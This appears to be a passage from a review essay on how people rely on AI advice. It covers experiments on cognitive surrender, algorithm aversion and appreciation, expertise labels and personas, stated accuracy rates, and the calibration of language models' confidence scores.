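Among people on fixed pay, the description raised the weight of advice by 0.09 on the first apartment and by about 0.05 on the last five. Among people paid for their own accuracy, it made essentially no difference on the first apartment. On later apartments, the data are too imprecise to show whether pay changed the description's effect. Perhaps people paid for accuracy had already raised their reliance as far as they wanted to, or focused more on the estimates than on the description of their source.

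It isn't clear why the description worked. It did not detectably raise participants' ratings of the algorithm's credibility. In a follow-up survey, 1,516 students rated the credibility of six versions that described different ways of combining the experts' price predictions with the algorithm's. The average rating was about 6 out of 10 for every version, whether the algorithm adjusted the experts' predictions or the experts adjusted the algorithm's. But every version included the experts, so the survey did not test whether including them matters.

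### Puzzles with a chatbot that is wrong half the time

The Vienna algorithm was consistently better than the people it advised, so they could benefit from it without telling good advice from bad. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, instead gave people a mix of right and wrong advice to study what they call cognitive surrender, which is adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. They distinguish this from cognitive offloading, in which someone hands part of a task to a tool but keeps thinking, as when using a calculator.

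Participants answered seven puzzles designed to suggest a wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people first think it costs 10. Participants with AI access could consult a chatbot as often as they liked. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short justification.

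The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory, and none earned money for accuracy. People without the chatbot solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Those with access solved 71.0% when it was set to be right, a rise of 25 points, and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, a drop of 14 points, although the abstract gives the drop as 15. People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they adopted 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

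The 80% figure overstates how often the chatbot's advice caused wrong answers. Many people would have given the same wrong answers without it, and the researchers did not collect answers before showing the advice. Someone who would have answered 10 cents anyway counts as following the chatbot if its answer is also 10 cents.

The fall in accuracy is a better guide than the adoption rate. People consulted the chatbot on 53% of the puzzles where it was wrong, so an overall fall of 14 points implies a fall of about 27 points on the puzzles where they consulted it. If they would otherwise have solved 46% of those puzzles, like the group without the chatbot, they still solved about 19%. They kept roughly two in five of the right answers they would have reached alone, which is a relative self-reliance of about 0.4. This is poor but better than the adoption rate suggests.

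The experiment also recorded people's answers but not how carefully they thought. Some may have read the chatbot's justification and found it convincing, which is a mistake but not necessarily surrender. Nobody had warned them that hidden instructions made the chatbot wrong half the time. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that deferring to a system that performs better than people can be reasonable.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not significantly less confident. Those who trusted AI more consulted the chatbot more often and were more likely to adopt its wrong answers. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to adopt them.

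### Twenty cents and immediate feedback

In their third experiment, Shaw and Nave recruited 450 people online. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. The control group received neither the bonus nor the feedback. Everyone also answered one puzzle, placed at random among the others, without access to the chatbot.

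| Result | No bonus or feedback | Bonus and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Correct when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Correct when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Right answers adopted, among people who asked | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Wrong answers adopted, among people who asked | 80.0% | 57.7% |

People in the control group adopted the chatbot's right answers 8 percentage points more often than its wrong ones. With the bonus and feedback, the difference was 35 points. This is the clearest sign in these experiments that an incentive scheme can help people distinguish right advice from wrong, but it does not show that money caused the improvement, because the same group received both the bonus and feedback. Feedback alone could have taught people that the chatbot was often wrong, which would have given them a reason to check its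 answers.

The scheme may also have worked by making people better at the puzzles rather than at judging advice. Their accuracy rose by 22 points on the puzzle they answered without the chatbot, more than it rose with the chatbot. When the advice was wrong, the control group kept 72% of its unaided accuracy (30.7/42.4) and the group with the bonus and feedback kept 71% (45.5/64.2). Right advice corrected 45% of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong in the control group and 47% in the other group. By this calculation, the two groups had almost the same relative self-reliance and relative AI reliance.

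Unaided accuracy was measured with only one puzzle per person, so this comparison could miss a moderate change in either ratio. But it suggests a simple explanation for the wider gap between how often people adopted right and wrong answers. Someone who works out that the ball costs 5 cents can easily see that 10 cents is wrong. If the bonus and feedback helped mainly by getting people to solve the puzzle themselves, they would help much less with questions that people can't answer by thinking harder.

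Across all the experiments, which had 1,372 participants, people's odds of answering correctly were about 16 times higher when the chatbot was right than when it was wrong. With a bonus and feedback, the gap in accuracy was still 35 percentage points. The gap was also large in a second experiment, which gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle.

### Ten cents on a turtle's colour

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, used six questions about small visual details in films, including the colour of the turtle in an animated film. People can't work out the answers to such questions by thinking carefully. The researchers chose details that written sources rarely mention, and the AI model they used got them wrong almost every time. The 3,132 participants across the five experiments could always decline to answer.

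In the first two experiments, where no money was at stake, people declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions without the AI, but only 6% and 3% when they could ask it. In the other three experiments, some participants earned 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while declining cost nothing. The table shows how the results changed when money was at stake.

| Experiment | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
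|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay rule explained at the start (812 people) | 17% → 21% | 1% → 2% | 28% → 33% | 10% → 17% |
| Reminder with every question (843 people) | 32% → 41% | 2% → 8% | 28% → 27% | 11% → 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically (853 people) | 35% → 39% | 1% → 7% | 27% → 27% | 7% → 14% |

In the first of these experiments, money reduced the average number of requests for advice from 5.44 out of six to 4.93. With a reminder beside every question, requests fell from 5.27 to 4.53. Correct answers became more common in all three experiments, but people with money at stake and access to the AI still did worse than unpaid people without access.

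Asking the AI less often explains only part of the improvement. In the first experiment with money, people stopped asking on about 8% of the questions. If they answered a third of these correctly on their own, their accuracy would rise by about 3 percentage points, less than half of the 7-point gain. They must also have rejected more of the advice they saw. The last experiment supports this, because accuracy rose by a similar amount even though people could not avoid seeing the AI's answer.

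Unlike in the puzzle scheme, payment here seems to have changed how people treated advice. Without payment, people with access to the AI gave 26% to 39% as many correct answers as people without it. With payment, they gave 52% to 59% as many. Trying harder to recall the films cannot explain this, because in two of the three experiments payment did not raise accuracy among people without the AI. The researchers did not record whether anyone looked up answers elsewhere, but if paid participants had often done so, those without the AI should have improved too.

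These results don't show that money made people better at telling good advice from bad. The advice was wrong almost every time, so anything that made people reject more of it would have raised their accuracy, including a general distrust of AI or ignoring it at random. Testing whether they could tell the difference would have required questions on which the AI was right.

### Why "I don't know" stayed rare

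A right answer earned as much as a wrong answer lost, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. In the first paid experiment, people with access to the AI answered 98% of the questions and got 17% right, losing an average of 6.4 cents per question. People without the AI lost only 1.3 cents per question, because they declined more questions and made fewer mistakes.

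Their stated confidence helps explain why the penalty did not stop them. Access to the AI raised average confidence on a 100-point scale from 30 to 76 when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when it was. Someone who really has a 74% chance of being right gains 4.8 cents on average by answering, so people who took their confidence literally were responding sensibly to the payments. They answered too often because they thought they were right, and the payments alone gave them no evidence that they were wrong.

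The researchers predicted that money would make people more willing to say "I don't know" and that the AI would weaken this effect, but they found no significant weakening in any of the three experiments. When a reminder accompanied each question, the share of declined questions rose by 6 percentage points with the AI and 9 points without the AI. Money and the AI seem to have affected people's willingness to decline largely independently, with the AI having a much stronger effect.

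The study does not show whether people stopped declining to answer because they trusted the AI, because having an answer available made it easier to commit to one, or because a fluent answer made them feel less doubt. It also does not show how people behave with an AI that is usually right. The researchers tried several more advanced models, which often answered correctly, although none got one of the questions right. With a reliable system, declining less often could be an improvement.

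### An earlier experiment with losses

Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, had earlier tried to make accuracy matter by describing pay as something people could lose. People often respond more strongly to a possible loss than to an equal gain. The researchers asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge whether each of 16 hotel reviews was genuine or written to deceive. The workers gave a first answer, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. The researchers chose reviews so that the AI was wrong on half, but did not tell the workers how accurate it was.

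Of the 85 people with usable data, 40 received a fixed payment and 45 could lose part of a bonus. For those who could lose money, each wrong answer cost 80 cents out of a possible $2 on eight high-stakes reviews and 10 cents out of $1 on the other eight. They changed 16.3% of their answers after seeing the advice, compared with 11.6% for those on fixed pay. But overall accuracy was 49% with losses and 48% without, about what guessing would give.

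Haduong and Smith nevertheless conclude that higher stakes made people use the advice more appropriately. Relative AI reliance was significantly higher with high stakes than with fixed pay (p = 0.008), while relative self-reliance did not differ. With low stakes, relative self-reliance was significantly worse. But both effects were tiny, at 0.023 and −0.021 on a scale from −1 to 1. Differences this small should not be statistically significant with only 85 people, so the tests probably counted individual decisions as if each came from a different person.

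People also had little chance of keeping any of the high-stakes bonus. Three wrong answers used up the whole $2, and someone with a 48% chance of being right on each review had only about a one-in-eight chance of making fewer than three mistakes. The workers received no feedback, so they could not know when they had lost the bonus. This experiment is best read as an early attempt to give reliance on AI real consequences, not as evidence that losses calibrate reliance.

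### One account of the conflicting results

These results are compatible if the effect of accuracy pay on reliance can vary. People who want the bonus have a reason to follow only the advice that seems better than their own judgement, so pay should make their decisions more accurate to the extent that they can tell good advice from bad. If they can't, pay should leave accuracy roughly unchanged.

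Effort can help people tell whether an AI's advice is right. Holstein and colleagues point out that accepting an AI's answer takes almost no effort, whereas working one out independently takes a lot. Accuracy pay gives people a reason to make that effort, but it helps only where effort improves their answers. It seems to have helped people solve logic puzzles, where they could then recognise the chatbot's mistakes. Extra time on the Vienna apartments measurably improved first guesses in only one of the two groups that received advice.

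| Study | Task | Quality of advice | Pay scheme | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arkes and others (1986), Ashton (1990) | Decisions with a rule or other aid | Potentially helpful | Financial incentives | Fell | Less benefit from the algorithm |
| Greiner and colleagues | Apartment prices | Much better than people's own estimates | Pay for own accuracy, or a tournament | Rose | No consistent gain |
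| Shaw and Nave | Logic puzzles | Right half the time | 20 cents and a lottery entry per right answer, with feedback | Rose for right advice, fell for wrong | Rose |
| *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* | Film details | Almost always wrong | 10 cents won or lost per answer | Fell | Rose |
| Haduong and Smith | Fake hotel reviews | Right half the time | Loss of 10 or 80 cents per wrong answer | More answers changed | No detectable change |

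The account fits the four recent studies reasonably well. The Vienna advice was consistently better, and people gave it more weight when they were paid. In the puzzle experiment, people with a bonus and feedback adopted more right answers and fewer wrong ones. In the film experiments, people sometimes remembered enough to reject a wrong answer, and did so more often when money depended on their answers. On the hotel reviews, people were no better than chance, so they had little basis for choosing between their own answers and the AI's. The maze study also fits, because larger payments reduced overreliance on the AI in a task where effort could expose its mistakes.

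The older results fit this account less easily, because people had a useful algorithm and pay seems to have made them rely on it less. They may have wrongly believed that they could identify its failures. The account would cover this case if it depended on whether people think they can identify failures, rather than whether they actually can. This version is more realistic, and it would also explain why people with a high opinion of the AI's film answers kept using them despite the penalties. But it could fit almost any result if researchers infer people's beliefs only after seeing how they responded to pay.

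### What would refute it

To test the account properly, researchers would measure people's beliefs before introducing any money. Participants would answer each question alone, see the AI's answer, and estimate the chance that each answer was right. Comparing these estimates with the correct answers could show how well people tell good advice from bad. Half of the participants would then be paid for correct answers on similar questions, with a mix of right and wrong advice. The researchers would vary feedback separately to distinguish its effects from those of pay.

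The revised account predicts that pay will increase reliance when people think the AI is more likely to be right than they are, and reduce it when they think the opposite. This account would lose support if pay made people reject more of the advice that they rate as better than their own answer. That result would support the old worry in its strongest form, because a mistaken belief about who was more accurate could not explain it. The account would also lose support if pay made people rely more on advice that they rate as worse, which might happen because following an AI feels easier to defend when money is at stake.

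The original version also predicts that pay will improve accuracy most when people's estimates distinguish right advice from wrong advice well, and hardly at all when the estimates are no better than chance. The account would be wrong about what limits people if those who could tell right advice from wrong well gained nothing from substantial pay despite making avoidable mistakes. It would also be wrong if pay led people who could tell right answers from wrong ones to adopt both more often by the same amount.

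An experiment could fail to find an effect because the payments were too small. The film experiments offered at most 60 cents, and the effect on people's willingness to decline was clearer with a reminder beside each question than with a single explanation at the start. Researchers would therefore need to vary the amount and check that participants had it in mind. Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026), in *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, registered a trial in which people count objects in three sets of 30 images. The task has clear right answers and people can do better by looking carefully, so it could show how the size of an incentive affects reliance when people can check the advice for themselves.

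## Labels, stated accuracy and track records as signs of AI expertise

Paying people for correct decisions gives them a reason to judge advice carefully, but they still need information to judge it by. Often they know only facts about the adviser, such as that it is an AI, that its maker compares it to a specialist, that it scored 80% on a test, or that it was wrong last week. These facts are expertise cues, information about the adviser that is the same for every recommendation. In the backpack experiment, the cue was whether the adviser was an expert or a novice, and deciders who committed money responded to it sensibly.

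An expertise cue can help people choose between advisers and decide how much to rely on the one they have, but it can't show which recommendations are wrong. Someone who knows only that an AI is right 80% of the time has to give each of its answers the same 80% chance of being right, including the wrong ones.

A stated accuracy rate is more useful to people who know something about each case themselves, because they can compare it with their own chance of being right and decide when to follow the AI. Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions. They have a 90% chance of being right on 25 of them and guess the other 75, so they average 60 right alone. The AI is right 80% of the time on both kinds. If the person knows this, they keep their own answers on the 25, follow the AI on the rest and average 82.5 right. If they think the AI is right 95% of the time, they follow it on every question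 and average 80. If they think it is no better than guessing, they have no reason to follow it and stay at 60.

### Abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the best-known work on how people respond to an algorithm's record. In its first study, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted where real business students had ranked in their class, as a percentile. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same information. Before the paid part, some participants saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus for ten more students, at $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

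People who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. This cost them money, since the model's forecasts earned an average of $1.78 and the participants' own earned $1.38. They were also less likely to choose the model over another participant's forecasts. The effect appeared again in a task where people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers and made almost twice as much error as the model. In the first airline study, the effect among people who had seen the model outperform them could have been due to chance (p = 0.11), but it was clear in a replication with 1,036 people (p = 0.002).

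Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistakes. In the first study, people who had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at about 3.1 out of 5, compared with about 2.6 among people who had. Participants' confidence in their own forecasts hardly depended on what they had seen.

Some of the lost confidence in the model was justified. Its practice forecasts missed by 23 percentiles on average. If the students' results were evenly spread, answering "50" every time would have missed by 25, so people who had expected a sophisticated model learned that it was only slightly better than that. Their own forecasts missed by 27, and their mistake was to lose so little confidence in themselves as a result. Poor accuracy doesn't justify the lost confidence in the airline task, where the model missed by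 only about four places out of 50.

In another study, of 206 people, participants who could earn a bonus for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the correct answer chose the model less often than those with stricter rules. They were more confident in their own forecasts but about equally confident in the model. Tying accuracy pay to an easy target can apparently make people less likely to choose a better adviser.

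These studies measured accuracy, but not whether participants could tell good advice from bad. Participants made a single choice that covered all the paid forecasts, so they could not follow the model on some students and overrule it on others.

### The same number from an algorithm or from people

Four years later, Logg and colleagues reported the opposite preference and called it algorithm appreciation. In one of their experiments, 202 people estimated a man's weight from a photograph, received advice and estimated again, with a chance to win $10 for accuracy. Everyone saw the same advice, 163 pounds. Half read that an algorithm had calculated it from earlier participants' estimates, and half read that it was the average of those estimates. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm was an average of 415 people's guesses.

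The weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the other label. People's confidence in their answers also rose more with the algorithm label, by 8.6 points out of 100 compared with 4.5. The man weighed 164 pounds, so the algorithm label brought people's estimates closer to the truth, though both groups would have done better to adopt the advice outright. The same label on bad advice would presumably have made their estimates worse. The experiment used only one question and one piece of advice, so it could not test whether people could tell good advice from bad.

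The two findings conflict less than their names suggest. Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Neither had Dietvorst's control group, which, as Logg and colleagues point out, chose the model more often than the human. People seem to view algorithms fairly favourably at first and turn against them after seeing errors. Many later writers nevertheless cited Dietvorst's 2015 paper as evidence of a general dislike of algorithms. When Logg and colleagues asked other researchers to predict the result of one of their experiments, the researchers expected people to prefer human advice.

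However, seeing errors cannot explain all the disagreement. In an earlier study that Logg and colleagues describe, people still preferred a computer's arguments about logic problems after seeing it err. In another, people who imagined themselves as patients followed a doctor's recommendation to have surgery more often than a computer's, although they had seen neither make a mistake.

### Making either source look like the expert

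Another possible explanation is that the human advisers differed in expertise, since the one in that last study was a doctor. *Who is the Expert?* (Hou and Jung, 2021) compared how earlier experiments had introduced their advisers. Experimenters had usually described the human as a physician, a financial expert or a "very well qualified person" in the experiments where people preferred the human, while the human was usually just another participant in those where people preferred the algorithm.

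Hou and Jung then reversed the preference by changing how they described the advisers. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk answered numerical questions, such as the percentage of purple in a mixed colour, and could revise each answer after seeing a suggestion. In the first experiment, the advisers were an "artificial intelligence system" and another worker, both of which had supposedly scored higher than most earlier participants. Participants gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.57 and the worker's 0.45. In the second, the human advisers were described as a group of experts with years of experience, while the algorithm only combined several workers' answers. Participants gave the experts' advice a weight of 0.58 and the algorithm's 0.45.

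A third experiment compared six descriptions. Each participant saw one human adviser and one machine.

| Adviser | Description | Mean weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Group of experts | Years of experience | 0.69 |
| AI system | Scored higher than most participants | 0.61 |
| Computer | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.56 |
| Algorithm | Combined several workers' answers | 0.51 |
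| Person | Picked at random from an earlier experiment | 0.44 |
| Mechanical Turk worker | Scored higher than most participants | 0.41 |

The weight participants gave to advice differed by 0.28 across the human descriptions but by only 0.10 across the machine descriptions. A study would have found algorithm appreciation if it had compared the AI system with the worker, but algorithm aversion if it had compared the algorithm with the experts. Advice from the worker who had beaten most participants received no more weight than advice from a person picked at random, so a modest claim of skill did little to increase reliance on a human adviser.

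Participants' ratings of each adviser's expertise statistically accounted for the reversal between the first two experiments. But participants gave these ratings after using the advice, so some may have rated an adviser highly because they had just followed it. Hou and Jung also excluded most participants, which left small samples of 47 out of 120 people in the first experiment, 36 out of 120 in the second and 129 out of 408 in the third. They registered the exclusion rules in advance, but one rule removed people for moving too far past the advice or away from it, which is the behaviour under study.

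The advice was the person's own first answer plus or minus a random number between six and nine. It contained no information, so the descriptions in these experiments were entirely unearned cues, which make an adviser look better without making its advice better. Following random advice harms people's accuracy by adding to the variance of their errors. Based on a rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations, the description of the experts added about twice as much variance as the description of the worker.

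An adviser with an unimpressive description can also be good. The algorithm that combined several workers' answers sounds basic, but the same procedure produced Logg's near-perfect estimate.

Two reviews agree that people's preference for AI or humans depends on the situation. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's summary, people preferred AI when they saw it as more capable than humans and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a slight average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. If responses follow a bell curve, a random person responding to a human would be more favourable than one responding to an AI about 56% of the time. Responses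 varied with the domain and the name the researchers gave the AI.

A label may also affect some recommendations and not others. According to *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, expert investors did not detectably change their evaluations when an AI recommended investing, because they doubted that it could use the tacit knowledge such a recommendation requires. Human advice did not produce the same one-sided pattern. The experts were selective about AI advice based on what it recommended rather than whether it was right.

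### Trusting a chatbot more and acting the same

Most of this work used statistical models or invented systems that produced a number. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied live conversation with a language model. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. The researchers told everyone truthfully which kind of adviser they had. The final sample of 572 people included those who gave the advice.

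Participants rated the AI as far more trustworthy than the human advisers (a difference of 0.92 standard deviations), and as more rational and convincing. But their average donations did not differ significantly, at £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

The donations are a crude measure of reliance. When advisers suggested an amount, the AI's suggestions averaged £36.70 and the humans' £35.90, so even people who followed every suggestion would have donated about the same in both groups. The comparison with the group that received no advice is more informative, because both kinds of adviser suggested more than that group gave, yet donations did not rise. A donation also has no correct amount, so the experiment cannot measure accuracy or discrimination.

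The ratings also can't isolate the effect of the label "AI", because the AI and human advisers behaved differently. The AI wrote about 525 words per conversation and the humans about 65. The AI also shared more facts about the charity and gave reasons more often. It affirmed what the participant had in mind in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. Participants who thought their adviser agreed with them rated it as less manipulative, whether it was a person or an AI. Agreement can therefore be an unearned cue too, if it makes people think better of an adviser that has told them nothing new.

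### Answers that sound expert

Language models can produce their own expertise cues. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the term "expert mimicry" for citations, orderly structure, assertive phrasing and a confident tone, which can make an answer seem authoritative. A model can write a made-up claim as fluently as a true one. Readers could use tone to judge a particular answer if it varied with the chance of error, but when every answer sounds equally confident, tone reflects only how the adviser writes in general.

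Readers respond to confident wording. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), people relied on 65% of answers that contained phrases expressing certainty. To estimate how often a person would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer, the researchers multiplied reliance rates like this one by how often each model was overconfident. The result was almost 10% for GPT-4o, the most accurate model they evaluated, and 40% for the small model Llama-3.1-8B. This method assumes that people follow confident answers equally often whether they are right or wrong, which is plausible for readers who don't know the subject but too pessimistic for those who can spot some of the errors. Bilingual participants relied on confident phrases less in German than in English, and more in Japanese.

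Users and companies can also ask for an expert manner by giving a model a persona, such as a doctor, a senior engineer or an investor. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compared answers to the same tasks with and without a persona. Personas improved the answers' organisation, professional register and signs of expert reasoning. They also made the answers less reliable in ways that a reader would find hard to notice, because the models became more likely to fabricate things and less likely to follow instructions exactly.

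Expert roles do not always lower the quality of an AI's answers. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) reports that the best expert-role version scored slightly higher than plain answers on medical (4.46 against 4.39) and psychology questions (4.45 against 4.39). Plain answers scored highest in finance, law, science and technology, and were clearest in all six fields. But the expert-role versions consistently scored higher on "expertise depth", so a reader who took depth as a sign of overall quality would have chosen the worse answer in four of the six fields.

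Both persona studies evaluated models' answers, but neither measured how people use them. Given Hou and Jung's results, people would probably give more weight to an answer signed by an "AI cardiologist" than to the same answer without the title. Testing this would require showing people the same set of answers, some right and some wrong, with and without the title.

### What a stated accuracy rate implies

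An accuracy rate can be checked, unlike a title, and it also seems able to outweigh a label. Hou and Jung describe nine studies by Bigman and Gray on whether people want machines to make moral decisions. Participants generally preferred humans, including a doctor over a medical computer, but they preferred the computer when its stated success rate was 95% and the doctor's was 75%. The studies measured attitudes, so they do not show how much people would use a computer's advice at a given success rate.

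Using the number properly is harder than it looks. People need to know how often the AI is right when it disagrees with them, and this is usually less often than its overall rate. With yes-or-no questions and independent errors, an AI with accuracy A and a person with accuracy H disagree whenever exactly one of them is right. The chance that it is the AI is:

A × (1 − H) / [A × (1 − H) + H × (1 − A)]

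| Person's own accuracy | AI right in disagreements, if 80% accurate overall | AI right in disagreements, if 95% accurate overall |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 93% |
| 70% | 63% | 89% |
| 80% | 50% | 83% |
| 90% | 31% | 68% |

The same published accuracy figure should therefore lead people to different decisions, depending on their own accuracy. If an AI is right 80% of the time, someone who is right 60% of the time should normally defer to it, while someone who is right 90% of the time should normally overrule it. A company that publishes only its system's accuracy doesn't give customers enough information to decide, because few people know their own accuracy and many overestimate it.

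Disclosing an AI's accuracy also fails when people want something other than accuracy. In the experiment on image concerns, participants knew how accurate the recommendations were and still replaced some of them with worse answers.

A stated accuracy rate may also come from a situation unlike the user's. When Maier and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5.5 directly to make the donation decision, it gave the full £97 to charity in all 20 tries. In conversation with participants, the same model suggested donating £36.70 on average. An accuracy rate a company measures on isolated questions could likewise be a poor guide to how often the model is right after ten minutes of discussion with someone who has already made up their mind.

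### Learning from results

People who distrust published figures can judge an adviser by its results, but results are noisy. If the AI that is right 80% of the time and the person who is right 60% of the time answer the same 15 questions, the person will do at least as well as the AI about 15% of the time. Among Dietvorst's participants who saw both sets of forecasts, 17% did not see the model do better. It is reasonable for someone who sees such results to conclude that the AI is no better, but they have too little evidence to tell.

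Outside the laboratory, people may never find out whether the advice they took was good. *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, by Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova, gives the examples of investment returns, which are too volatile to show whether a strategy was good, and medical treatment, where nobody learns what another treatment would have done. The researchers tested whether people can instead judge an adviser by what it recommends. The 307 participants guessed the colour of a ball that a computer had drawn from a jar of ten, six or seven of them green and the rest blue. A computerised adviser was equally likely to be perfect, always naming the right colour, or defective, naming it half the time.

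Advice gives some evidence about the adviser even before the answer is known. With seven green balls in the jar, a perfect adviser says "green" 70% of the time and a defective one 50% of the time. Participants who hear "green" should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that the adviser is perfect from 50% to 58%, and those who hear "blue" should lower it to 38%. About half of the participants did not change their estimate. They still tended to follow the advice when guessing, so it changed their view of the ball but not of the adviser.

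Participants lost little by neglecting this evidence, which may be why they neglected it. It should have changed a decision only when an adviser had said "blue" and seven balls were green. Buying a second piece of advice was then a mistake, but buying and following it reduced earnings by only about 11 points on average, compared with the 500 earned for a correct guess. More worryingly, participants who had just guessed correctly tended to buy the same amount of advice again, although each of the fifteen rounds had new advisers and the last result gave no information about them. Users of AI systems could make the same mistake by judging a new model on their experience with an old one.

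People sometimes return to an AI's advice after seeing it make errors. In the lemonade game, many players stopped taking the advice after one bad recommendation, but take-up recovered as the adviser resumed giving good advice. Dietvorst's participants made their choice once and received no feedback afterwards, so they had no chance to reconsider. Aversion may therefore be most likely to last when a bad first impression leads people to stop using a system, because they then no longer see evidence that could change their minds.

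The opposite problem, relying too much on an AI, arises when people don't notice its errors, as most people in the puzzle experiments didn't. Feedback might correct this, but the puzzle experiment that gave feedback also offered a bonus, so the effects of the two can't be separated. Feedback could also make people rely on the AI too little, because someone who learns only that an AI is often wrong has reason to reject more of its good answers along with the bad ones.

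A more detailed record avoids some of this. Suppose an AI answers equal numbers of questions on two subjects and is right on 95% of the first and 65% of the second, or 80% overall. Its user is right on 75% of both. A user who knows only the overall rate does best to follow the AI every time and gets 80% right. A user who knows both rates follows it only on the first subject and gets 85% right. As the categories get narrower, the information shifts from describing the adviser to describing the individual recommendation.

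## Confidence scores and explanations for each recommendation

A confidence score or an explanation concerns a single recommendation, unlike a label or an overall accuracy rate, so it might show people which recommendations are wrong. It helps people follow right recommendations and reject wrong ones only if it differs between the two and people understand it and act on it. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps people only if they can check it, find a better one or leave the question open.

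### Calibrated but useless

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the AI is right, so that 90% of the answers with a score of 90% are correct. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. Its score is 90% on 50 of them, and it gets 45 of those right. Its score is 50% on the other 50, and it gets 25 of those right. Both scores are calibrated. A user who is right 70% of the time on either group can follow the AI on the first 50 questions and answer the others alone, which gives 80 right answers on average.

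Suppose the same system states 70% confidence on every question. This score is also calibrated, but it gives the user no reason to treat any answer differently from the others, so they average 70 whatever they do. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant score of 60%.

Scores can also separate the better answers from the worse ones while overstating how often the system is right. Suppose the system showed 99% for answers that are right 90% of the time, and 90% for answers that are right half of the time. A user who took the numbers literally would follow every recommendation and get 70 right.

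Researchers often use the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to measure how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The two-level score in the example has an AUROC of 0.74, and the constant score has an AUROC of 0.5.

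AUROC measures how well an AI's confidence scores separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. Published values for factual questions are mostly between 0.70 and 0.85, according to Yona and colleagues. They simulated a well-calibrated system that had an AUROC of 0.71 and was wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its error rate to 5%, the system had to withhold 52% of its correct answers. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%, and the loss became negligible only at 0.95 or above. Someone who follows only the most confident answers can therefore avoid most errors, but has to redo a lot of work that the AI got right.

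### How well current models' confidence matches their accuracy

Language models calculate a probability for each word they produce, and researchers can sometimes derive a confidence score from these probabilities. Many commercial systems don't reveal the probabilities, so their users can only ask the model for a confidence score.

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) compares the stated confidence of 11 models, none newer than 2025, with their accuracy on six sets of questions. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones, as people are. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. On the hardest version, where the guess had to be within a year, average confidence was 34%, but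 the true chance of being right was under 10%.

To explain this pattern in people, the researchers favor the explanation that confidence follows difficulty only loosely, so it falls too little when questions get harder. In the same test, the gap between confidence and accuracy averaged about 4 percentage points for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and 15 points for the other models.

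ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, including some from 2026, on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions. They used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and guessing among four options with 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best at 0.103, while five models did worse than the guesser.

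The researchers conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated. But its Brier score matched Claude's to three decimal places, so this comparison is very weak evidence for the claim. The Brier score also combines calibration with discrimination. Gemini was right on 82.7% of the questions and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% confidence every time. Its actual score was lower, so its confidence did help to separate right answers from wrong ones.

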